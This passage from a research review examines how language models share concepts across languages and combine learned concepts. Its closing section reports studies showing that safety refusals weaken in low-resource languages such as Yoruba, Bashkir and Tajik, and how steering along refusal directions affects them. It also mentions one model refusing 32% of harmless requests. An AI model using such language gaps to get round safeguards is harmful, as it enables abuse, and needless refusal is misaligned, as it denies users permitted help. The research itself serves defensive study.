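Riemenschneider and Frank then switched on the "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish text and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, it wrote in Spanish about earthquakes. At step 400,000, it wrote English sentences such as "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." Switching on neurons found with Swahili text never made the model write in Swahili. The concepts had become less tied to the language they came from, but the model tended to express them in English and Chinese.

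This history fits the idea that models merge languages to save space but doesn't establish it. Riemenschneider and Frank did not vary the model's capacity while holding everything else constant, and they saw the same trends in a version of BLOOM with over twelve times as many parameters. That version may still have had too little capacity for dozens of languages, but the languages could also have started out separate and merged later for other reasons.

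*When Meanings Meet* questions whether separation comes first. It follows EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages, through 26 checkpoints using activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. The patches were averages over several languages. In one example, the researchers averaged activations from translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. They then took a prompt asking for a French translation of "seelik", Estonian for "skirt", and replaced the word's activations with the average from a chosen layer onward. If each language had its own code, the average would be a meaningless mixture, so a model that still writes "moulin" (French for "mill") must be using a code that the languages share.

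For most language pairs, even early in training, the patched model produced the intended word at least as often as the unpatched model did when asked to translate it. Patches made from English alone had an early advantage when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than patches averaged over other languages. The researchers concluded that language-specific representations don't form long before shared ones. Patching helped most with output in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, so a model can have a shared representation of a concept and still have trouble expressing it in a particular language.

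Some of the apparent gains came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the patch changed the model's answer from the fruit to the expected "attorney". Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging over many languages removes the ambiguity. Counting correct words doesn't distinguish this effect from a better representation of the concept.

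The BLOOM and EuroLLM histories may be compatible. BLOOM's language-specific stage was clearest at step 10,000, within the first 3% of its training. If EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints were evenly spaced, they would be about 4% of training apart, so a similar stage could have ended before the first checkpoint. Blum and colleagues' small models also separated or unified their languages early in training.

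### Models that share nothing

Both accounts so far concern a single model that learns several languages. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, instead compared models that had each learned just one language, from different texts and with no shared parameters. An audit found that English made up at most 0.1% of the main training sets for the other languages.

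To compare two models, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when sentences that are similar to each other in one model are also similar to each other in the other:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the two models' representations of the same list of sentences, and HSIC measures how strongly two such sets depend on each other. Rotating either set leaves the score unchanged. Over 36 pairs of languages, CKA averaged 0.76 for translated sentences and 0.18 when the researchers shuffled the list so that the sentences no longer matched. Related languages scored higher than unrelated ones, with 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Five larger models from different research groups, with different designs, averaged 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

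Zhou and colleagues then looked for the rotation W that best turns one model's representations into the other's:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition lets W rotate or reflect the points but not stretch them. Fitting W on about 4,000 translated sentences raised the share of new sentences correctly matched to their translations from 0.2% without the rotation to 88.7% with it.

The same rotation also worked for patching activations from one model into another. The researchers took the English model's activations at the name of a country in a sentence about its capital, rotated them, and put them into the German model as it completed a sentence about another country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance and 98% when the activations came from the German model itself. The lowest result among four other languages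 was 66%. These figures count any increase in probability, so they don't show how often the German model would have given the first country's capital as its answer.

Limited capacity and shared parameters can't explain this resemblance, because the models had no parameters in common. They also hadn't learned from translations. The common structure most likely comes from the texts, which describe the same world in languages that organise information in similar ways. But the models could not use each other's representations until the researchers applied a rotation, and fitting that rotation required translated sentences. Plausibly, representations of different languages have a similar shape because the texts describe the same world, and joint training aligns those shapes inside one model.

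Zhou and colleagues connect their result to the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a common statistical picture of reality, whatever their design or training data, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no agreement on what the models are converging to.

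Part of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over many layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question. The dispute matters less for Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, because their matched and shuffled scores come from the same models.

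### Code, images and sound

Shared representations within one model extend beyond languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model maps different kinds of input into one common space in its middle layers, then converts the result into the required form at the end. The hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines meanings from the different senses. It predicts that the representation of an input will be closer to that of its equivalent in another form than to that of an unrelated input. Wu and colleagues found this for English and Chinese sentences, for "5+3" and "five plus three", for images and their captions, and for sounds and their labels.

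They also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step, converting activations into word probabilities, to an earlier layer. When Meta's Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its activations after layer 17 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself, until layer 31. At a comma in a list of Python code, the middle layers of Llama 2 were close to the English word "and". When a model trained mainly on Chinese processed English text, its activations passed close to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear central language but still represented translations similarly. The shared representations seem to be closest to whichever language dominates training, which fits the finding that similarity to English predicts translation quality between other languages.

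To test whether models use this common space, Wu and colleagues used English words to shift a model's activations while it produced other kinds of output. Adding the difference between "Good" and "Bad" to Llama 3's activations changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using words from those languages. For arithmetic, they gave the model "4=1+", which it would normally complete with 3, and pushed its activations from "three" towards "two". The model wrote 2 and then added "+1" to make the sum correct. With a strong enough push, this happened in over 90% of cases. If the push had only made the digit 2 more likely, that would not explain the added "+1".

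Anthropic reports similar sharing in Claude. Besides replacing "opposite" with "synonym", its researchers replaced the features (recurring, interpretable patterns of activations) for "small" with those for "hot", again taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. To test how general this sharing was, they compared the features active for paragraphs on many topics with those active for their French and Chinese translations, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for languages with different scripts. English was still the default output, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

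### Where sharing breaks down

If limited room were the main cause of sharing, larger models should share less. Anthropic's comparison suggests the opposite, but Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found something closer to this prediction. They gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to measure whether the intermediate layers were closer to the answers in English or in the question's own language. The middle layers were closer to English in the smaller models and shifted towards the question's own language in the largest ones.

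Lim and colleagues measured transfer from one language to another by taking the questions a model answered correctly in the first and calculating the share it also answered correctly in the second. In most comparisons, models were less accurate in languages they processed further from English, and those languages received less transfer. This link was generally weaker in larger models, which may have enough room to store the same knowledge separately in several languages.

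The researchers also shifted the models' activations by the average difference between English and another language. Shifting Gemma 2 2B towards English made it more accurate, and shifting it the other way made it less accurate. This is better evidence than the correlations are that processing languages separately can stop knowledge from transferring between them. Larger models improved less, and the largest Qwen model sometimes became more consistent with English but less accurate.

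It isn't clear whether Lim and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about the effect of model size. Anthropic counted features that became active in both languages, while Lim and colleagues measured how close the model's internal representations were to words in one language or the other. A larger model could share more concepts across languages and also do more processing specific to each language. Anthropic compared only two models, so applying both measures to one family of models would be a better test.

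Sharing also changes how a model represents each of the languages involved. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of the same design, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. They aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" lies between red and white.

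In all 32 comparisons, English concepts differed more between a bilingual model and an English-only model than between English-only models that started from different random parameters. This gap remained when the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same amount of English. It was largest in the middle layers on average, and the same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

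Learning Chinese could not have moved the model's English concepts if the model had kept the two languages entirely apart, so the result points to some sharing. It does count against a neutral code, in which each language would connect to the same preexisting meanings. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each bilingual condition, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. They also measured only internal representations, and the shifts may have no effect on what the models write.

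### When is a representation shared and used?

Similarity between representations is the easiest property to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that languages share them, since even an untrained network represents translations somewhat alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers who rely on similarity alone can mistake a spurious correlation for a representation, and recommends studying what representations do when a system performs a task. Patching is one way to do this.

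A successful patch does not always show that two languages share a representation. Zhou and colleagues' separate models passed a patching test only after the researchers fitted a rotation between them. Without the rotation, the patches did worse than chance. A patch that needs a fitted conversion shows that two codes contain matching information, while one that works unchanged within a single model, as in EuroLLM, is evidence that both languages use the same code. The best evidence is also specific, meaning that the patch changes the concept as predicted without changing the output language.

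A model may use a shared representation when researchers insert it but normally get its answers another way. To rule that out, researchers can suppress the representation at realistic strengths and check whether performance falls in both languages. They also need to run this test on the behaviour in question, because most of the patching experiments here concern single nouns, capitals or simple opposites. A model that represents "mill" the same way in French and Estonian may still have no shared representation for deciding to refuse a request.

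## When do separately learned concepts combine into an untrained ability?

To translate between two languages it never saw paired, a model has to combine reading one with writing the other. Similarly, an image generator trained on blue circles and red triangles may or may not be able to combine the concepts "blue" and "triangle" to draw a blue triangle. Researchers can study this easily with simple shapes because they can control exactly which combinations the training data contains.

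### Drawing a small blue triangle

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, and either large or small, giving eight possible combinations. Instead of a written prompt, the models received three numbers giving the shape, colour and size. The 5,000 training images covered only four combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles.

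The other four appeared only in testing. Three of them, such as the large blue triangle, differ from the nearest training combination in one property. The fourth, the small blue triangle, differs from every training combination in at least two.

The model first learned the combinations nearest to those in training. By the fourth pass through the training data, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but nearly everything was red, the more common colour in training. Around the 20th pass, it began to use blue for the combinations one property away. It suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle around the 40th pass. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned combinations in order of distance.

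Success also depended on how many training examples the model had and which ones. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for it to learn to change an object's colour, but it needed more to change the shape. In another version, the only small objects in training were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on missing combinations didn't fix this and sometimes erased concepts it had already learned.

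The order was similar for photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, but the model learned one unseen combination before some of the trained ones. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the uneven numbers of men and women in the data.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, so one wrong property made the whole score low. For the small blue triangle, the model learned shape and size well before colour. The score therefore stayed low until the colour was right and then jumped, whereas an average of the three probabilities would have risen smoothly. The researchers call this multiplicative emergence, and suggest that it partly explains why large models seem to gain abilities suddenly.

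If a task needs three skills, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the model's chance of completing the task is the product of the three skills' success rates.

| Reliability of each skill | Success on the task if skills are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0–50% |
| 90% | 73% | 70–90% |
| 99% | 97% | 97–99% |

When a task requires three skills and success at each is independent of success at the others, a model that improves from 50% to 90% reliability at each skill goes from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. If the skills instead always fail on the same attempts, a model that is 50% reliable at each completes the task half the time. If their failures overlap as little as possible, it never completes the task. The independence assumption therefore matters a lot for unreliable skills and very little for very reliable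 ones. The calculation also assumes that combining the skills is not itself difficult.

Okawa and colleagues give a similar formula for learning over time. If a model has probability *p* of learning each skill at any training step and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all *n* skills by step *t* is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^t]^n

If a model has a 10% chance of learning each skill at each step, it has a 90% chance of having learned a given skill after 22 steps, all three of a set of three after 32, and all ten of a set of ten after 44. A task that needs ten skills therefore takes only twice as long as a task that needs one, so many combinations can become possible within a short period. This calculation assumes that the model learns each skill independently of the others.

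The same multiplication applies to long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that a model with a constant accuracy *p* per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99% accuracy that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. They tested whether accuracy stays constant by having language models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 steps, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

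Researchers have long disputed whether sudden abilities are real or a product of the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 sceptical argument that all-or-nothing scores jump while smoother measures of the same models improve gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees that such scores exaggerate the jumps, but lists tasks where performance jumps even with partial credit, including French–English translation measured in BLEU. The sceptics are largely right about multiplicative emergence, since the jump disappears if the scores for the parts are averaged. But an all-or-nothing score is the right one when a partly correct result is useless, and someone watching only that score would still have little warning of the jump.

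Some sudden gains in ability during training may have a different cause. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that language models abruptly gained abilities such as copying text, at times that depended on their random starting parameters. Each gain coincided with the model learning attention patterns, which determine which parts of the text it draws on. Transferring these patterns into an earlier version of the model could bring out the ability early, so they were apparently what the earlier version lacked.

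### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out

A model can also have an ability before an ordinary test detects it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At first the models drew something close to one of the training combinations. They learned colour faster when the red and blue differed more, and size faster when the large and small circles differed more.

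The researchers tested copies of the model saved during training in three ways: using the ordinary prompt, using an exaggerated prompt specifying a stronger blue than any in training, and adding the component for "blue" directly to the model's activations. Across five training runs, the exaggerated prompt and the direct change worked reliably from about step 6,000. The ordinary prompt worked from about step 8,000 in some runs and failed throughout in others.

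Both methods started working at about the same step in training, and neither worked before then. This suggests that pushing a model towards blue reveals the ability rather than supplying it. The researchers also put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into copies from earlier in training, and ordinary prompts then began to work at about that same step. The models had apparently learned to combine size and colour by then, and spent the later steps learning to connect the prompt to that ability.

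A model can gain an ability long before ordinary prompts elicit it. In a test on photographs of faces, the training set had no women wearing hats. Changing the model's activations could produce an image of one from about training step 500,000, but ordinary prompts still failed to do so after 2 million steps.

Incomplete labels make it more likely that ordinary prompts will fail to elicit an ability the model has. Park and colleagues removed the word for "red" from half the prompts for red triangles, much as captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red. Exaggerated prompts for a blue triangle worked perfectly from about step 1,000 of training, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

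As with PaLM's translations, a failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a tester starts out 50% confident that the ability is present, and ordinary prompts fail to elicit it 60% of the time when it is, as in those five runs, one failure should lower that confidence only to 37.5%. Further failures add little evidence if every prompt fails for the same reason.

This complicates Okawa and colleagues' suggestion that developers may not have to remove every harmful image from the training data. Their models needed a minimum number of examples to learn a concept, so removing enough images to stay below that minimum might be enough. But they measured this minimum with ordinary prompts, so a model below it could still have the ability in hidden form. The minimum also differed between shape and colour within one small model.

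Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, used a different method to generate unseen combinations with trained diffusion models. They started from a single image of the combination, used the model to find typical images resembling parts of it, and combined these into a guide for generating new images. This worked better on coloured digits and faces than using the starting image alone. However, the result is weaker evidence of a hidden ability because the starting image already shows the combination.

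### What helps concepts combine

Training on more combinations of concepts helps models recognise unseen combinations much more than training on more images does. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image-recognition models on pairs of properties such as colour and shape. When training covered three of nine possible combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on the other six, even with four times as many images. With under 10% of combinations in training, the models did no better than chance on the rest, but with more than 75%, their accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

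The models that did well had representations that were close to additive, meaning that the vector for a blue triangle was roughly a vector for "blue" plus a vector for "triangle". If so, a model can work out an unseen combination from three known ones:

blue triangle = blue circle + red triangle − red circle

Uselis and colleagues proved that if representations are exactly additive and the vectors for the individual properties are sufficiently independent, two combinations per property value are enough to recognize all the others. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 of the 10,000 combinations would be enough. However, their own models became strongly additive only after training on more than 75% of combinations. Larger models trained on far more images were additive for only some properties.

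One of these larger models was CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested versions of it on images containing objects that never appeared together in its training data. When the models had to find the image that matched a caption, they did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. Success rose with the geometric mean of how often each object had appeared in training:

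f = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000. Adding 1,000 images of the common object barely changes the mean, while adding 1,000 of the rare one raises it to about 33,000. The rarest object therefore tends to limit performance, as the least reliable skill does in multiplicative emergence.

This result has two limitations. First, some supposedly new pairs may have appeared together in training images, because an object counted as present only if the caption mentioned it and an image tagger detected it. Second, a model can find an image that contains a dog and a skateboard without knowing which is on top. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only combinations of objects, and they expect results to be harder to predict when a model must match several objects to their properties.

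The training objective can matter too. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) compared DiT, a diffusion model that predicts continuous values, with MaskGIT, which builds an image by choosing codes from a fixed list. Trained on the same shapes, DiT produced the unseen combinations, while MaskGIT struggled, especially when a combination differed from the training examples in two properties. The researchers then tested the differences between the models one at a time. Replacing MaskGIT's choice among codes with a prediction of continuous values helped most. Keeping the codes but also training MaskGIT to predict continuous internal representations partly fixed the problem.

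Like Park and colleagues, they found that complete labels help. Even DiT failed on some unseen combinations when each label was missing 10% of the time.

It isn't clear how far this applies to language. In one small test, Farid and colleagues trained a Llama model on arithmetic puzzles with one special rule at a time, then gave it puzzles that combined two rules. It solved 12.3% when it reasoned in continuous internal states and 4.9% when it wrote out its steps. Both scores are low, and the researchers can only speculate about why continuous objectives help. Choosing from a fixed list doesn't always prevent learned concepts from combining, because Google's translation system chose its word pieces that way and still translated between language pairs it hadn't been trained on.

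### Linking sound and depth through images

Separately learned concepts can also come from different media. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, describe a Meta model that handles images, text, sound, depth maps, heat images and motion-sensor readings. All of its training pairs included an image or video. Video supplied the sounds, for example, and captions supplied the text. A separate encoder for each medium turned its input into a vector, and training reduced this loss:

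L = −log [ exp(q·k/τ) / (exp(q·k/τ) + Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ)) ]

Here *q* is the vector for an image, *k* is the vector for the matching sound or depth map, and the *k*ⱼ are vectors for unrelated ones. The constant τ controls how heavily the loss penalizes unrelated vectors that are close to *q*. The loss falls as an image moves closer to its match and further from the rest. If the sound of barking and the word "dog" both end up close to pictures of dogs, they are also fairly close to each other.

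That doesn't guarantee a close match between the sound and the word, which could be 60 degrees apart even if each lies within 30 degrees of the picture. In practice the match was close enough to be useful. Using only text descriptions of 50 kinds of sound, ImageBind identified 66.9% of recordings correctly, compared with 68.6% for a model trained on sounds paired with text. The best specialized system scored 97%. On a larger sound collection, ImageBind did much worse than the model trained with text, scoring 17.6 against 28.4 on a different measure.

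On one test, it recognized the type of indoor scene from depth maps 54.0% of the time, where chance was 10%. A CLIP model given the depth maps as grey images scored 41.9%. All these scores measure links to text, so they don't show how well the model connects sound directly with depth.

In ImageBind, a larger image encoder improved recognition of depth by 7% and of sound by 4%, even though the encoders for those media stayed the same size. Images link the other media much as English links languages in many translation systems, and Girdhar and colleagues also make the comparison with zero-shot translation. However, ImageBind's training explicitly pulled the representations together, while Google's translation training did not. Such links matter for safety because a refusal tested only in writing may also need testing in speech and in each language.

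### From toy models to large ones

Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, which are useful for forming hypotheses but can't settle questions about humans. One difference is that real training data has many more gaps. Colour and size varied continuously in their images, so the models saw many intermediate values.

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, with several objects in most scenes and ten values for each property. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers left more of them out of training, and larger datasets only partly compensated. Combining two objects' colours was easiest, followed by colour with number, then colour with position. When the models got a number wrong, they were usually off by one, but their errors in position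 had no clear pattern. In scenes with more realistic objects, models often drew only one object when asked for two they had never seen together.

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a widely used image generator from 2024, on about 1,500 captioned images for each skill. It got better at placing objects but worse at counting, even as its training loss fell, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

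*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found partial support for the idea that models learn the parts of a task before the whole. The researchers measured the accuracy of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters throughout training, on 53 simple tasks and 38 that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 it reached the threshold before one of its parts and in three before both, perhaps because the model had found a shortcut or because the separate tests are harder than they look.

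The researchers then tried to predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training, using tasks with similar internal representations. Across nine models, predictions based on both simple and combined tasks were off by an average of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 24 for predictions based on simple tasks alone. Progress on simple tasks was informative, but it left out much of what determined when the models could combine them.

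## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

An early sign that safety training in English might carry over to other languages came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written, then on the contractors' rankings of the model's own answers. Over 96% of this data was English, but the model also followed instructions in other languages. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 listed ideas for other stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French.

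Ouyang and colleagues gave only hand-picked examples, and noted that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. They considered the result important because having people supervise a model on every task would be too expensive.

However, following instructions and refusing harmful ones are different abilities. During InstructGPT's training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and the model usually did what it was told even when the result could be harmful. If helpfulness carries over to other languages but refusals don't, training in English makes a model more useful to people with harmful aims who write in those languages.

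*Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) later measured how well helpfulness carries over to other languages. Human raters scored a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned only in English, at 1.77 out of 2 for helpfulness in English and 1.35 in other languages. Its answers in those languages were mostly fluent and coherent, but less accurate. For example, it explained the rules of American sports well in English but often made them up in other languages.

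### Reducing toxicity in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether English training could make models write less abusive or obscene text in other languages. Their training data was 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that minimizes

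Loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the preferred continuation and *y*⁻ is the other one. *p* is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, and *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely and the other less likely, compared with the original model. Since all the examples were in English, the loss did not directly reward any change in Korean.

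The researchers then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages, generated 25 short continuations of each, and scored them with an automated toxicity rater. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Model | Parameters trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
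| Llama 2, 7 billion | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because of how they were trained rather than their size. To save computation, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in each of them. The smaller BLOOM model also stayed more toxic when they trained it this way than when they trained the whole model.

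The training made the text somewhat less fluent by an automated measure. Part of this drop may be an artefact of the test, because many of the prompts already contained toxic words, which made a toxic continuation more natural.

To explain the spread, Li and colleagues looked at the neurons in mGPT. In each layer, part of the computation is a sum over neurons:

output = Σⱼ f(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

The vector kⱼ determines which inputs activate neuron *j*, and vⱼ is what the neuron adds to the model's activations when active. The function *f* is fixed. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxicity in English comments, then found the 100 neurons whose vⱼ most resembled the classifier's learned weights. Of these, 36 were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

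Many of the 36 neurons responded to toxic prompts in many languages and made related words more likely in several languages at once. One, for example, promoted words about propaganda and corruption in both English and Russian. Turning down these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The English preference training had also reduced their activity in every language. This is good evidence that English training reduced toxicity in other languages by suppressing neurons the languages share, at least in mGPT, the only model examined this way.

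Toxicity fell most in languages that mGPT represents much like English. To measure this similarity, the researchers checked how often they could find a sentence's English translation by comparing the model's representations. Across languages, the accuracy of this search correlated with the percentage drop in toxicity at 0.73, and at 0.59 to 0.78 in three other models. Hindi, Korean and Czech improved least. The toxicity rater supports only languages with a fair amount of available text, so the study leaves out the languages where transfer is most doubtful.

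### Refusals from English to Yoruba

Refusals are less consistent across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and gave them to several models. They then translated the answers back into English, and an automated classifier judged whether the model had complied. These are the compliance rates for three of the models in seven of the languages:

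| Model | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba, a West African language with about 47 million speakers, is the extreme case. Llama 3.1 also answered 29% of the requests in Korean and 25% in Japanese, though neither is a low-resource language. The developers may have included other languages in their safety training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of safety training in English.

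Some newer models comply with harmful requests at almost the same rate in English and other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested models on 200 harmful English requests and translated variants in 60 languages. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B complied with 0.5% of the English requests and 0.4% of the translated ones, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with 0% and 0.4%. Olmo 3.1 32B, an open American model, went from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, so an English-only test would have missed the problem. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

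GPT-OSS-20B had a low rate, but it also refused 32% of harmless requests with similar wording, while Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. These figures may be too high, since human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a request labeled harmless was harmless.

### A shared signal for refusing

A model could fail to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba because it has no way of refusing in that language, or because the requests don't trigger the refusals it already has. Wang and colleagues investigated this by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, at a chosen layer. They computed this difference, called a refusal direction, for each language and found that the directions were nearly parallel.

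The researchers also tested whether changing the activations changed refusals. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2's activations reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well. Suppressing a direction from any language in which the model reliably refused weakened refusals across languages. The model therefore normally uses part of the same mechanism to refuse in different languages.

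What differs is how clearly the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which for each request is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is the request's average distance from others in its own group, harmful or harmless, and *b* is its average distance from the other group. A request at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 4 from the other scores 0.5, and one equally far from both scores 0. In Llama 3.1, the average was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two groups, as if it had not settled which kind they were.

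The silhouette score doesn't reliably predict compliance. In Gemma 2, languages with lower scores have higher compliance rates across all five languages with published scores. In Llama 3.1, German has the lowest score but a compliance rate of only 3.5%, while Yoruba scores 0.32, higher than Chinese or Thai. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight group, which raises the score even though the group isn't well separated from the harmless one. The German result is harder to explain. The score counts distance in every direction, but perhaps only distance along the refusal direction matters.

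### Where the shared signal fades

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The resource class in the table runs from 0 (fewest digital resources) to 5 (most).

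| Language | Resource class | Compliance rate | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 5% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 62% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 88% | 0.046 |

Ivanova concludes that refusal directions carry over between languages to varying degrees. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik fell by about half, as it did in Yoruba in the earlier study.

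The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and worked nearly as well across languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect on refusals in any language tested, including their own. That would make sense if the model rarely refuses in those languages, because the difference between its responses to harmful and harmless requests would then have little to do with refusing.

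At the layer where Ivanova measured it, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. It was closer to the English direction in later layers, while the Tajik direction was closer in earlier layers. A signal related to refusal may therefore exist in these languages at a depth where the model doesn't normally use it. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also finds that depth matters, with safety signals most widely shared in the middle layers but strongest in other layers. It reports that refusal is independent of language in some model designs but not in others.

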